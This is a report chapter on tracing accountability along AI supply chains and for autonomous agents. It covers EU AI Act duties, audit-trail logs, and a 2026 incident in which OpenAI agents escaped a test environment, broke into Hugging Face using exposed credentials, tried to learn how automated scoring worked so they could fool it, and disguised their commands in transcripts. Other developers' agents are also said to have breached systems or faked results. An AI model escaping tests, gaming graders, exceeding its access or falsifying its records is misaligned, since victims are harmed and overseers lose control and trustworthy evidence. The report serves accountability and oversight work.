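| Data supplier | Where the data came from and how its workers labelled them | What it collects and how it checks it | Which models learn from the data |
| Chip or cloud company | Who uses its machines, and how much | Access to the machines | What the finished model does |
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, and the faults it found | Training, updates and terms of use | How most customers use the model |
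| Company that adapts the model | What it changed and with which data | The extra training and its own tests | The original training and most later uses |
| Application builder | How its software feeds the model and shows the answers | Instructions, checks and screens | How anyone trained the model |
| Deployer | The purpose, the staff and the complaints | Whether to use the system, and who checks it | Faults that firms further up have found |
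| User | The case in front of her | Whether to accept the answer | Almost everything behind the screen |

A company can appear in several rows. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, rent out computers and sell access to their own models and other companies' models. A deployer may also supply data unintentionally if the developer improves the model using what the deployer's staff type into it.

The names for these roles also vary. BSA calls the companies in the middle of the supply chain integrators. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model, while EU law uses it for the organisation that uses the system. Two firms could therefore sign a contract that leaves testing to "the deployer" and each think the term refers to the other.

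### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but beyond that it may not even know who is involved.

Suppose a chain runs from a data supplier to a developer, then to a company that adapts the model, a software company and finally a hospital, and each can see only two steps in either direction. The developer and the hospital cannot see each other. Only the adapting company, in the middle, can see everyone, and Reed and colleagues note that such companies are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

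Identifying a firm also does not establish what it did. Reed and colleagues give three reasons a risk may stay hidden from the organisation that uses the system. A supplier may know about the risk and keep it confidential, or it may not know it has created one. The risk may also arise only when several firms' products work together.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that this undermines laws based on risk assessment. A firm assessing a risk needs to know how the model was made and how people will use it, and often no firm knows enough about both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably unsuitable for these chains. That seems too strong for a product with a fixed purpose. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the company selling the finished system can in principle test its performance without help from its suppliers,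 although the suppliers' test results make it easier to find the cause of a fault.

An AI supply chain can also change from one use to the next. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, one firm's service detects a face in a video and passes the image to a second firm's service, which identifies the person and may trigger a third firm's service to raise an alert. If no face appears, the second and third firms are not involved. An investigator may therefore not be able to tell which firms were in the chain until after the event.

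Developers' ignorance of how their models are used is partly a choice. Cobbe and colleagues found in 2023 that companies selling access to AI models typically billed by use and made few if any checks on who their customers were or what they intended to do. If developers had to know their customers, as banks do, they would learn more about how people use their models. But they would see only a step or two further along the supply chain, because a customer may have customers of its own.

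### What an outsider can map

An investigator who can't obtain the contracts might start with public information. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. They searched for 36 providers of AI models, then used a language model to extract the investments, partnerships, sales and other relationships between organisations that each document described.

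After cleaning, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers counted a continuing relationship once for each month in which a document mentioned it. They checked 50 extracted relationships by hand, confirming 45 in full and finding one error. They could no longer check the sources for the other four.

A few companies account for most of the links. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most, and the best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of established ties between companies. Cen and colleagues also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's share of the links. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. For chips and computing, the index was 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal companies, although 740 companies appeared in that part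 of the map. The equivalent figures were 28 out of 1,204 for models and 38 out of 559 for data.

The study also looked for chokepoints, companies that connect otherwise separate groups. In chips and computing, Nvidia had ties to 165 organisations outside its own group, while AMD came second with 48. A fault at such a company could spread widely, but a legal duty on a few companies near the top of the chain could also protect many firms below them.

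These figures count reported ties and don't measure market share. Famous companies attract more coverage, and the search began with model providers, so the map is densest around them. Cen and colleagues say that concentration is rising, and the share of the best-connected 10% did rise. But the number of equal companies implied by the index also rose, which suggests that concentration fell.

The map's gaps matter more for tracing than its totals. About 80% of the links rest on a single document, and private deals don't appear. Even a complete map would show only that a software company buys from a certain supplier, not which version of which model drafted a particular patient's prescription. To establish that, an investigator needs documents that the firms themselves hold.

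### One prescription, four firms

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general model. A second company, the adapter, trains it further on notes from American hospitals to improve its handling of medical language. A software company uses the adapted model in an application that drafts prescriptions from patients' records. A hospital in Europe buys the application.

One of its doctors is treating a child with a serious infection. The child weighs 20 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of the antibiotic per kilogram, or 300 milligrams. The application sends the model the number 20 without a unit. Many of the American notes gave weights in pounds, so the model reads the weight as 20 pounds, or about 9 kilograms, and drafts a dose of 136 milligrams. The doctor has 30 drafts to approve that hour and signs this one. The child gets less than half the medicine she needs and ends up in intensive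 care.

Each firm can offer a defence. The developer had documented that the model tends to guess a missing fact instead of asking for it. The adapter's model had done well in its tests, which all included units. The software company had dropped the units to keep its messages short, which had caused no trouble with its previous model. The hospital had tried out the application on adults, who usually get a fixed dose whatever they weigh.

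To find all this out, the investigator needs something at every handover that leads her one step further back:

| Step back | What she needs | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| From the patient to the application | An entry in the patient's record naming the application, its version and the doctor who approved the draft | The wrong dose began as a draft |
| From the hospital to the software company | A contract term that entitles the hospital to the exact message sent to the model, the reply, and the model's name and version | The message had no unit, and the software company had recently changed models |
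| From the software company to the adapter | Documentation of the adapted model, including the input it expects and the data behind it, and a contract term that obliges the adapter to help with investigations | The adapter used American notes and never tested a weight without a unit |
| From the adapter to the data supplier | A data sheet giving the origin of the notes and the units in them | Many weights were in pounds |
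| From the adapter to the developer | A lineage record, which names the exact model that the adapter started from and lists every change, and the developer's list of known faults | The developer had warned that the model guesses |

One missing document can stop an inquiry. If the hospital has no right to see the message, the investigator may trace the error only to the doctor, who signed a wrong prescription and looks careless.

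The same documents could have prevented the accident if the companies had also passed them down the supply chain. The developer's warning reached the adapter, which didn't pass it on. If it had, the software company might have put the units back. If the software company had told the hospital it was changing models, the hospital would have had a reason to retest the application, perhaps on children this time.

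### Three ways to divide responsibility

Knowing what happened doesn't settle who should have prevented it. One approach is to assign duties by role before anything goes wrong. BSA supports this, on the principle that "responsibilities should fit the role of the company". In the hospital case, the developer would have to document the model's faults, and whoever adapted it would have to document the extra training. The software company would have to document the design of its product, and the hospital would have to document how it supervises the staff who use the product.

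Assigning duties by role gives every firm a list of tasks in advance and avoids absurd demands, such as asking a hospital to explain how a developer trained its model. But all four firms could complete their tasks and the child would still get the wrong dose, because the fault lay in the handover between the adapter and the software company. A role-based law therefore has to make one firm responsible for checking that the parts work together. The software company is the natural choice because it assembles them.

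Another approach is to ask who controlled the thing that went wrong. The software company controlled the message, the adapter controlled the choice of notes, and the developer controlled how readily the model guesses. The hospital could not change any of these, but it decided to use the application for children and gave each doctor about two minutes per draft.

EU law already uses versions of this test. Cobbe and colleagues explain that in data protection cases, the EU's highest court has held that a company can be responsible for processing it influences, even if it never has access to the data. The company isn't normally responsible for earlier or later stages that it doesn't influence. The facts count for more than what the contract calls each party.

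Control doesn't have to be technical. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines on labelling AI content, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and how to use it. A company that only hires an advertising agency is not a deployer, but one that chooses the agency's AI tools probably is. By that reasoning, the hospital can't escape responsibility just because it never touched the model.

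The weakness of this test is that a firm can control something without knowing it is dangerous. The software company could have restored the units at any time, but it didn't know the new model might assume pounds.

A third approach, which legal economists favour, places the duty on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the software company could restore the units for €2,000. The adapter could spend €5,000 on a check that rejects any weight without a unit. The hospital could spend €150,000 a year to have a pharmacist recalculate every child's dose, and the developer could spend €3 million to retrain its model to ask for missing facts.

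The software company is the cheaper choice if only one or two applications drop the units. Fixing each application costs €2,000, while the adapter's single check costs €5,000, so the adapter becomes the cheaper choice once three applications share the fault. If 40 applications use the adapted model and all of them drop the units, fixing them separately costs €80,000. Only the adapter is likely to know how many customers it has, so a court or regulator would need its records to apply the test. The developer's fix is expensive, but it might also prevent wrong guesses in thousands of products unrelated to medicine.

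Reed and colleagues would combine several of these ideas. They would allocate responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, but keep the regulated organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital, primarily responsible. Patients and inspectors would then know whom to approach first. The hospital would also have a reason to demand good documents from its suppliers, although this would achieve little if the suppliers could refuse.

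In this case the three approaches give mostly the same result for the software company and the adapter. Roles are most useful before work starts, because firms need to know their duties in advance. Control and cost are more useful afterwards, for correcting the result when a company's role label doesn't fit what it did.

### Contracts and bargaining power

BSA's argument relies on the same division of knowledge that NTIA found, in which developers know the model and deployers know how people use it. This description is largely accurate, but BSA treats the division as inherent to the business, when companies have partly created it by deciding what to ask and tell their customers.

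Contracts can widen the gap between power and responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues describe large providers that offer small customers take-it-or-leave-it terms. The providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at any time, while denying responsibility for the consequences of its use. They also typically claim that under data protection law they are only processors, which act on the customer's instructions and have fewer duties, even when they use the customer's data to improve their own services.

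In the hospital case, the developer's terms might require customers to check every answer and accept responsibility for any medical use. The adapter can't negotiate with a company hundreds of times its size, so it signs and puts the same term in its contract with the software company, which does the same with the hospital. The hospital, which knows least about how the errors arise, ends up promising to catch all of them. Liability law separately determines who finally pays for the child's treatment, but a hospital that has made such a promise starts in a weak position.

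Pathak's *Traceability for privacy* describes a similar mismatch in EU data protection. Under regulators' guidance, organisations that deploy an AI model have to ensure that its training data came from a lawful source, yet they have no technical means of auditing the developer's training records. In some other cases with complicated chains, regulators have not traced responsibility at all. When France's data protection authority fined Google and the clothing retailer Shein, it held the parent companies directly responsible without working out which layer of technology had caused which fault. This is an efficient way to enforce the law against a group that controls most of its own chain, but it would be less fair in the hospital case, where four separate companies each made a different mistake.

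Suppliers also have a reasonable point, since a developer with a million customers can't study each one's plans. Schnurr warns that if suppliers find their duties uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to supply high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do a great deal of good. A law could meet both concerns by letting a supplier limit what it promises about uses it doesn't know of, while forbidding it to withhold information about known faults or refuse help after an accident.

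### The EU AI Act's answer

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into AI systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties. It must include the tasks the model is meant for, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must also keep a fuller technical file for the authorities.

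The Act then imposes heavier duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. In the case, the provider would be the software company. The provider has to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and monitor the system after sale.

Article 25 transfers those duties to another company, making it the provider, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the hospital had skipped the medical application and told its doctors to work out doses with a general office chatbot, the hospital would probably have become the provider. The chatbot's maker would then have to cooperate with the hospital and supply the necessary information, but it could avoid this obligation by clearly specifying in its terms that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk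 system. The hospital would still have a provider's duties, without any right to the maker's help.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the software company, this could include the adapter's test results, notice of updates and, subject to safeguards, access to relevant logs.

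The text leaves unclear how far up the chain this duty reaches. The software company deals only with the adapter, so it can't sign an agreement with the developer. Schnurr, who wrote for a Brussels think tank with support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, recommends that information pass along the chain, with the adapter getting what it needs from the developer under their own contract. He also recommends limiting the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

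Together, these proposals would be practical, but the adapter would have to explain to the software company how the model behaves, while the developer would owe the adapter only what their contract included. Schnurr accepts that the Act largely leaves out these upstream relationships and asks for guidance. A stronger rule would require every supplier that has agreed to help with a high-risk system to obtain the same promise from its own suppliers.

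Much of this will not apply for some time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that proposes doses would probably count as a medical device. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems in service before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though the position of public authorities is less clear. A private hospital that buys the application in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the protection of Article 25, unless something like changing the model counted as a significant design change.

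### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies such a model counts as a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did.

Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵. The adapter's extra training took 2 × 10²² operations, which is less than 0.1% of the original and one five-hundredth of the threshold, so the adapter does not become a provider. The model rules therefore don't require it to document the American notes. It would owe the software company that information only through a written agreement under Article 25, once the high-risk rules apply.

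The result can be different if the original model was trained with less computation. If the developer used 6 × 10²³ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²³, and a company that used 3 × 10²³ to adapt the model would become a provider. Its duties would cover only the modification, so it would have to document its own changes and data but not the developer's original work.

If a company that modifies a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing went into the original, the guidelines instead use a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²² operations to adapt the smaller model in the last example. If it knows the original figure, it is well below the threshold of 2 × 10²³. If the developer has kept that figure secret and the company can't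 estimate it, the same work exceeds the 3.3 × 10²² threshold and makes the company a provider.

The one-third test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from duties that suit a large laboratory. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A few hours of extra training can weaken a model's safeguards or, as in the hospital case, make it work in pounds. Small changes can also add up. If three companies modify a model in turn, each using a fifth of the original computing, they add 60% in total, but none of them reaches the one-third threshold.

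A better trigger might combine the amount of computing used with a short list of changes that always require documentation, such as training a model for medical use or removing its refusals of dangerous requests. The adapter would then have had to disclose where its notes came from without taking on every duty of a frontier developer.

### Where tracing breaks

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run them without signing an individual contract. The developer has no reliable list of users, so it can't warn them all about a fault or recall a dangerous version. The AI Act also exempts open-source models from most of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk, and exempts suppliers of open-source components from the written agreement under Article 25. The Article 25 exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, but a developer that has published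 its weights may have nobody to sign an agreement with.

Open weights make an investigator's job easier in another way. She can run the exact model herself, send it the number 20 with and without a unit, and see the dose change. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, she needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer may have updated or withdrawn that version by the time she asks. Requiring developers to keep old versions for some years would give investigators much of the same benefit without requiring the weights to be published.

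Lineage records are least reliable when companies combine or imitate models. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. This takes little or no training, so the one-third test would rarely apply, even though the merged model may behave unlike any of the originals. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an older one. The new model can pick up the older one's behaviors, including harmful ones, without containing any of its weights, so the weights alone may not reveal where a fault came from.

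There are too many AI models to trace by hand which ones were derived from which. Cen and colleagues cite a study by Laufer and others that covered two million models on Hugging Face alone. A platform could require anyone who uploads a model to name the models it was derived from. Honest developers would comply, but someone who had distilled a competitor's model in breach of its terms would have good reason to leave that model out.

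Trade secrecy blocks the tracing of responsibility even when everyone knows who supplied what. A developer may refuse to reveal its training data or security weaknesses because rivals or criminals could exploit them. The AI Act's preamble states that suppliers' duties should not compromise trade secrets. Schnurr suggests sorting information by sensitivity. A supplier could publish a model's purpose and general operation, share test results with customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party.

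That would suit the hospital case well. The adapter could tell the software company which units its model requires, and an independent examiner could confirm where the notes came from without publishing them. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 provides no separate legal basis for sending information to a regulator instead of to the company that needs it. An examiner's assurance is also less useful after an accident, when the software company needs to know exactly what to repair.

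Some harms have no single faulty part. The adapter's model worked when it received units, and the software company's short messages had worked with another model. Each product could have kept passing its own tests. Cobbe and colleagues point out that guarantees about separate components may not hold once they are combined, especially if each firm tested for different dangers. The best remedy is to test the finished system under realistic conditions, which for the hospital would include children.

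Agents make responsibility harder to divide and trace because they can choose services while they work. An agent that screens job applicants might consult a search engine that its maker never arranged to use. The search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and Schnurr considers a written agreement infeasible for such a brief connection. Nobody could have tested the combination beforehand, and an investigator can identify the services involved only if they were recorded at the time.

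## Records that connect an AI agent's action to a company

An AI agent can do something on a stranger's computer that nobody at the company running the agent asked for. The computer's owner has to find out which company ran the agent before anyone can divide the responsibility.

### Why agents are hard to trace

Suppose a clinic discovers on Monday that something copied its appointment list over the weekend. If it was an AI agent, there may be no person who wanted the list, as there would be in an ordinary break-in. A company might have asked its agent on Friday to compile statistics on waiting times and left it running. On Sunday, several thousand steps later, the agent might have copied the clinic's list to get the figures.

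The clinic's records cover only what happened on its own computers. If the agent logged in with a password it stole from a receptionist, they show the receptionist's name. If it connected through somebody else's computer, they show that computer's address. The company's records cover what happened on its side, including the task, the model and the starting time. Somebody has to match the two sets of records to connect the agent's action to the company.

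Tracing an action to a company gets harder when agents work in groups. One agent might find the password, a second might log in and a third might copy the list. Agents can also take orders from each other. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) checked a random sample of 30 of the agents involved and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent.

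To connect the clinic's break-in to a company, an investigator needs four kinds of record:

- A log of what each agent did, kept so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
- An identifier that ties the agent to the company or person operating it.
- The versions of the model and of its instructions at the time.
- The approvals, which name who let the agent run, for how long and with what access.

The approval records matter most for individual responsibility. They can show who let the agent run unsupervised for a weekend with internet access, even though nobody told it to enter the clinic.

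### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log, or audit trail, for a model's whole life. Software adds an entry whenever someone trains, tests, releases or changes the model, and while people use it. Each entry records the time, the person or program that acted, and identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment.

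Human decisions go into the same log. Staff can record an approval, a waiver of a normal safeguard, or a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, the reasons and any limits.

The log uses hashes to reveal tampering. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different code. The program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

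hash of entry 4 = H(entry 4, hash of entry 3)

If someone edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash, entry 4 no longer matches. An auditor can recalculate the whole chain and find the first mismatch.

A hash chain doesn't stop someone who controls the entire file from altering it. They can edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, or delete the last entry and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. An outsider can detect the change only if they hold a recent hash from before it was made. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service, having each organisation sign its entries, or letting a neutral party run the log. They present these measures as ways to strengthen the basic design, but such safeguards are essential when the log may become evidence against the company that keeps it.

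One of the paper's examples is a bank that adapts a model to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable for him. At many firms, the facts the bank now needs would be scattered across emails, settings files and several tracking systems. With an audit trail, the bank might find something like this (the dates and details are invented):

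| Date | Event | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Approval | The risk committee allows version 1 to answer questions about standard mortgages |
| 10 March | Release | Version 1 goes live for some users of the bank's app |
| 2 May | Change of settings | An engineer gives the assistant new instructions |
| 14 May | Conversation | The time, the version, and hashes of the customer's question and the answer |
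| 20 May | Approval | The risk committee approves the new instructions |

The customer got his advice 12 days after the instructions changed and six days before anyone approved the change. The bank knows which engineer to ask, and it would naturally ask why the committee learned of the change so late. It could also prevent a repeat by having its software block any change without a logged approval. The paper suggests rules of this kind for high-risk uses.

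The log doesn't establish that the new instructions caused the bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues accept that it shows the order of events and that people have to judge the cause. The bank could investigate further by asking the same question under the old and the new instructions.

The design also helps when several firms are involved. A developer can give the bank a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with the model's version and a few harmless details. The bank's auditor can verify that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, while the developer keeps its training data private. The auditor would still need the developer's permission or legal authority to read the full entry.

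Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version of the log that connects to common AI software, which is good evidence that the log is practical to build. They have not yet studied whether auditors can use it well or whether it changes how companies behave.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that never reached the log. OpenAI described how this happened with the audit logs it provides to business customers. In November 2025, it set up part of a service incorrectly while reorganising it, and that part stopped sending some events to the logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and there was no alert for a drop in the number of entries. OpenAI found out in February 2026, after a customer reported the problem. A company that wants to rely on its logs therefore has to test regularly that events still arrive.

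### Identifiers for agents

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of agent identity in November 2026, with the technical side developing quickly. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Products such as Microsoft Entra Agent ID help a company identify and manage its agents.

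These systems can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act. Blycha and colleagues point out that the systems can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent, or whether anyone validly gave it authority. For example, a hotel's booking system may confirm that an agent holds a valid key, but if the key belongs to a software company that runs agents for thousands of customers, the hotel still doesn't know who agreed to pay for the room.

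One proposal is an independent registry that would tie each agent to an identified person or company. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and revoking an agent's registered authority would work as a legal off switch. The registry's designers are promoting their own proposal, and they list agents outside the scheme among its limits. They leave open who would govern the registry and how well it would work in practice.

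A registry would work much like car number plates, which help the police find a car's owner but are less useful when the car is stolen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used its real users' login credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. A registry would have helped only if Hugging Face could also have recognised and refused unregistered agents posing as those users.

Identifiers might have been more useful inside OpenAI. Many of its agents shared one credential for an internal system that supplied them with software, so a login there did not show which agent had made it. The agents also named themselves, and the outside investigators at first mistook one name for a project phase. Giving each agent its own credential is much easier than introducing an international registry, because a developer can do it alone.

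### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems after leaving a test environment. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent passing messages to others and notices forbidden internet access |
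| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an agent test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
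| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity linked to a test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company logged more than 17,000 events from an attack and could tell that an autonomous agent system was behind it. But it didn't know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open one that anybody could download. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

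Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A smaller victim might not have had the staff or machines to do this.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating the alert of 19 July, which at first seemed unrelated. Its staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI computer and the same outside account in its own investigation.

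These matches required records from both companies. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, OpenAI would have found some stolen credentials but no reported attack to match them to. If OpenAI had deleted the files or never contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had only a computer name and an account that belonged to someone else. Making the link took seven days from the end of the attack, and would probably have taken far longer if either company had stayed silent.

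OpenAI had some of the relevant records weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June its monitoring raised an alert and people looked at it, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI said the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the importance of the agents' messages at the time.

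OpenAI's report traces the attack to a company but not to a person. It doesn't name whoever gave the advice on 27 June or approved the restart on 7 July. There may be good reasons not to name junior staff in public, but a regulator would need to know who these people were and what they had been told.

### What the outside investigators added

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

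They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI (2026) had named both models in July but had not said what share of the agents used each.

The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. A developer that only hid the solutions would therefore leave much of the motive in place.

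Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had interfered with it. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. All the examples were small. Still, even honestly kept logs can mislead investigators if a company's agents can influence what goes into them. The company should therefore record agents' actions from outside the environment in which they work.

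The three investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although some of the attacking agents had used the same model. Its analysis contained mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

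### The wider search

OpenAI kept looking for other incidents. On 28 July it said its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It also said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services.

Outsiders found further agent activity in public places online. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents had exchanged messages on the wiki and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Fortune (2026) described nearly 30 edits by agents on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries in a log that anyone could read. Senator Blumenthal later asked OpenAI in a letter how it had missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks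 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and will take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A single computer reading one gigabyte per second would need 50 million seconds, or about 19 months. OpenAI can divide the work among many computers, but someone still has to decide what they should look for.

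OpenAI sent the notices for unauthorised activity in general, not only break-ins, and it says the attack on Hugging Face remains the most serious incident it has found. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. That figure counts losses of control, while the number of notices counts organisations, so both could be correct. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar complains that OpenAI still hasn't said how often its internal models exceeded their limits in the past year, or how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone.

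Other developers have this problem too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest case occurred at least 91 days before the disclosure. In August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked into another organisation's systems during a security test after a configuration error gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

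### When the clock starts

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later.

California's limit of 15 days and New York's of 72 hours both start at discovery, so a developer that found the access on 8 September and reported it two days later would have met either deadline. If the developer had known from the first day, 84 days would be more than five times California's limit and 28 times New York's. A report to a state office would not by itself have informed anyone in Australia.

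Regulators therefore need a record of when a company's staff first noticed something and what they understood at the time. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI seems to have reported promptly, telling the victim on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. But it had found on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its own systems, and a stricter rule could have required a report then, six days before the attack began.

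### What good records cost

Agent logs can contain highly personal material, such as patients' letters if the agent handles a clinic's correspondence. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording hashes and basic details where possible, keeping the full text in a more restricted store, and logging everyone who opens it. They also warn against using such logs to watch workers.

Keeping only hashes of messages protects privacy but makes later investigations harder. Investigators can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of a message is genuine, but they can't practically reconstruct the message from the hash alone. Deleting the text quickly has the same drawback. A developer that kept its agents' transcripts for only 30 days would have lost those from May by the time the attack made them important in July. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records of risky tests for a year or more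 and delete text from routine customer use much sooner.

The logs also need protection. The Vanderbilt log exposed one user's access key as well as the agents' queries. A central store of everything a company's agents have done would attract thieves, since it could contain thousands of passwords. The developer should remove passwords from the records before storing them, and the people who run agents should not be able to edit the records.

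Storage is fairly cheap for a large developer. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, 50 petabytes would cost $1 million a month. Searching and understanding the data takes much more time, as OpenAI's review and the outside investigation both show. Smaller companies have less data, but they may have nobody who can search it.

The hardest problem is that the company under investigation controls most of the evidence. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the earlier incidents in training and its own handling of the attack. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held the agents' earlier messages. The investigators said OpenAI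 confirmed that the replacement erased those messages, but OpenAI wrote in its own report that it preserved the old system's storage.

The investigators accepted no fee, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders. They praised OpenAI for giving them more data when they asked. Their report is much better than having only the company's account, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout.

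METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Public authorities have tried to get the records directly. In August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI for all its material on this intrusion and any earlier ones. California issued a subpoena in September, but said in November that OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

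As an inexpensive safeguard, every developer could send the latest hash of its agent logs to an outside body each day. The hash would not reveal the logs' contents, but the developer would risk discovery if it rewrote older entries. Investigators would still need a legal right to read the entries and a rule specifying what the developer must record.

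## Liability and penalties once responsibility is established

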